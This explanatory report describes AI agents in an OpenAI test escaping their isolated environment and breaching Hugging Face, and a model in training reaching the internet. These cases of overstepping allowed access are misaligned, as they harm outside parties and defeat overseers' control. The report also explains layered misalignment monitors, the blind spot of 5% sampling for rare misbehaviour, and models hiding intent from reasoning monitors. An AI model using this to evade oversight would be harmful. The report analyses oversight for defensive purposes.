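OpenAI already had monitors for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend. It had concentrated them on employees' use of its leading models and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the monitors were not running in the cybersecurity tests where the incident began. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

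If that is right, OpenAI had a suitable control but had not applied it to this work. The incident therefore suggests that a company's idea of where the risk lies can become outdated as its models improve. It is only weak evidence that monitors can't detect misbehaviour by capable models. The earlier warnings also point to another problem, which is that alerts do little good unless someone acts on them.

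### Monitoring after the incident

OpenAI tightened its controls substantially after the breach. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company kept its largest planned run on hold and, for two weeks, paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives numerical rewards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that staff must now stop a process unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false. The process also stops if nobody is available to investigate.

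By the end of October, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and test of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, as well as all internal use of its Codex agent. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automatic layers before a person responds:

1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal numbers. OpenAI sets them to miss as little as possible, at the cost of false alarms.
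2. A model reviews the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reads more of the history and can run code to examine the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, another automatic investigation compares the agent's record with network logs and other data.

The last layer uses outside evidence, which can reveal an action even if the agent's text doesn't mention it. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that a random 5% of the activity passed by the first layer's classifiers still goes to the reviewing model, as a safeguard against misses. If the classifiers always missed one kind of misbehaviour, it would have to occur 59 times before there was a 95% chance that the sample included it. The sample is therefore useful for common problems but unlikely to catch a rare one. Activity from the most advanced training runs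 and internal Codex use skips the classifiers and goes straight to the reviewing model.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying the July incident. It says the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that no one has published an independent validation of this result. OpenAI had also learned from the incident before it improved the monitors, so detecting it is less impressive than detecting a new one would be.

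An incident in September provided a better test. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. Detection and response worked this time, although the preventive control had failed again. One success can't establish how often the monitors miss escapes, because an undetected escape wouldn't appear in the record.

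### Why firms may pay for controls late

A firm benefits from a better model from the first day of use, but a better control helps only when it prevents a loss, and the firm may never learn that the loss would have happened. Managers therefore have a reason to upgrade the model now and the control later.

The company He and colleagues studied fits this argument. Its target counted merged requests, so the official figure showed the extra output but not the fall in human review. The study covered only one company, though, and didn't test whether the target caused the shift to automatic review.

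OpenAI's behaviour can support either side. It expanded its monitoring only after a damaging incident, but it has since paused training several times and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which presumably cost it money. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its new requirements slow its releases. A public failure can evidently change what a company is willing to pay for, at least for a while.

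### Whether model-based checkers can keep up

The optimistic reply is that the checkers will improve too. Trębacz and colleagues expect this of OpenAI's code reviewer, because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. A model can read every line of them without tiring, which seems to be an advantage over people approving routine actions. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged changes needed bug fixes later, though they don't say how many fewer.

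Using a model to run the checks is a good way to handle growth in volume. When a firm doubles its model's output, it can double the number of checks the same day, whereas new human reviewers take months to hire and train.

Upgrading the checker along with the worker helps less with harder errors. If a firm moves both to the same new model, they lose many of their old faults but share those that remain. In the example at the start of this section, the worker made half as many errors but the checker missed twice as large a share, so the firm was no better off. A more capable checker could do much better than that, but the firm can't tell from its general ability whether it does.

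The reply also assumes that what the checker reads will contain evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves this out. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor, so a more capable model can give its checker less evidence, and a checker that reads everything may still miss misbehaviour.

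Developers who try to fix this problem by penalising a model in training whenever its reasoning reveals bad intentions could make it worse, because the model may learn to leave the intentions out of its reasoning instead of giving them up. METR therefore counts it in OpenAI's favour that the company doesn't train against the reasoning. METR also found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse ones. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to evade detection. A fall in alerts is therefore reassuring only if other tests show that the monitors still work.

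People may also rely too heavily on the checker. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more. Someone in that position is unlikely to notice when the checker starts to miss things.

The firm should expect a model-based checker to keep up with the volume of work and with careless mistakes, but should test whether it keeps up with other problems. It should also keep checks that don't depend on a model's judgment. A program that adds up the invoice lines will catch a wrong total as reliably from a strong model as from a weak one, provided the lines are right.

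### Making releases depend on tested controls

One way to stop the controls from falling behind is to delay each new use of a model until the controls for it are ready. Other industries do this with safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to show that the system is safe enough, so a lack of known problems isn't sufficient.

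OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. The requirement would apply during training, not only at release, because the July incident involved a model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. According to its November account, a model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release.

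How strictly a condition of this kind is applied depends on the people who decide whether a model has met it. OpenAI's decisions may go to an internal advisory group, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but neither has proposed a level that would trigger limits. Setting a level in advance would make it harder for a company to argue against limits when a launch is due.

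The invoice firm's condition could be that a new model may post entries without human approval only after the check has caught 60 out of 60 of the model's double entries. This would show with 95% confidence that the check misses less than about 5% of them. Until then, a person reads every entry the model makes.

Bodkin and colleagues instead propose making releases depend on whether people understand the research behind them. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible for it to explain the design, code and results without help from an AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to stop releasing anything that depended on the work until they could. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release. The company wouldn't need many audits to detect a widespread problem. If a quarter of its projects would fail, 17 random audits would have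 a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, it would need 90 audits for the same chance.

This proposal hasn't been tried, and a team can understand its work perfectly and still be wrong. But it does test the team's understanding, which the other tests leave out. The invoice firm could ask the manager who set the approval threshold to explain, without consulting the model, why it is at that level and which errors the check can't catch.

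### Limits on volume and permissions

A firm can also limit the other terms of the formula. The strong check rejects 12.5% of entries, so a clerk with time to resolve 150 rejections a week can handle at most 1,200 invoices a week. If the firm sends 2,000 through, about 100 rejections will be left unresolved each week, and the clerk will be tempted to approve them unread. The firm should hire another clerk or improve the process before it raises the volume.

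This gives up some of what the model could save. He and colleagues suggest a less restrictive approach: planning reviewing capacity along with output. A company would set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and keep track of the code that no person reads.

A firm should set permissions by listing the actions a model is allowed to take, so that any new ability stays blocked until someone has considered it. If the firm lists only forbidden actions, a model that gains a new ability is permitted to use it until someone thinks to forbid it.

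Even this protection is weaker against a model that is good at finding software faults, because software enforces the list. OpenAI concluded from the July incident that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, puts several barriers around them, and has teams of its strongest models try to get out. The invoice firm's model is much less likely to attack the firm's computers, but the firm should still keep the bank's own payment limit, which is outside its accounting system.

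### A budget for testing again

Companies usually schedule reviews by the calendar. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to reassess its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise them when further training changes a model's capabilities or a new connection to other systems raises the risk. These additional revisions matter because six months is a long time in this field. For example, Anthropic released three models relevant to He and colleagues' company between September 2025 and February 2026.

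Retesting also gets more expensive as the worker improves. The firm needed 3,000 old bills to collect 300 natural errors from a model that was wrong 10% of the time. For a model that is wrong 1% of the time, it needs 30,000 bills, or 30 weeks' worth. If last year's accounts are also wrong 1% of the time, about half of the disagreements between the model and the accounts will be mistakes in the accounts. A person would have to settle about 600 disagreements, at a cost of $3,000, to find 300 model errors.

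The firm can reduce the cost of testing the check by using only difficult bills or the expensive kinds of error, but it should still count that cost when deciding whether to upgrade. Reducing errors from 100 to 50 saves $400 a week in undetected errors if the check still misses 20% of errors, and nothing if it misses 40%. Testing the check on 300 of the new model's errors would take 6,000 bills and about $1,500 of a person's time, or roughly four weeks of the hoped-for saving. The firm should set that money aside before it switches and ask its vendor for notice of every change to the model.
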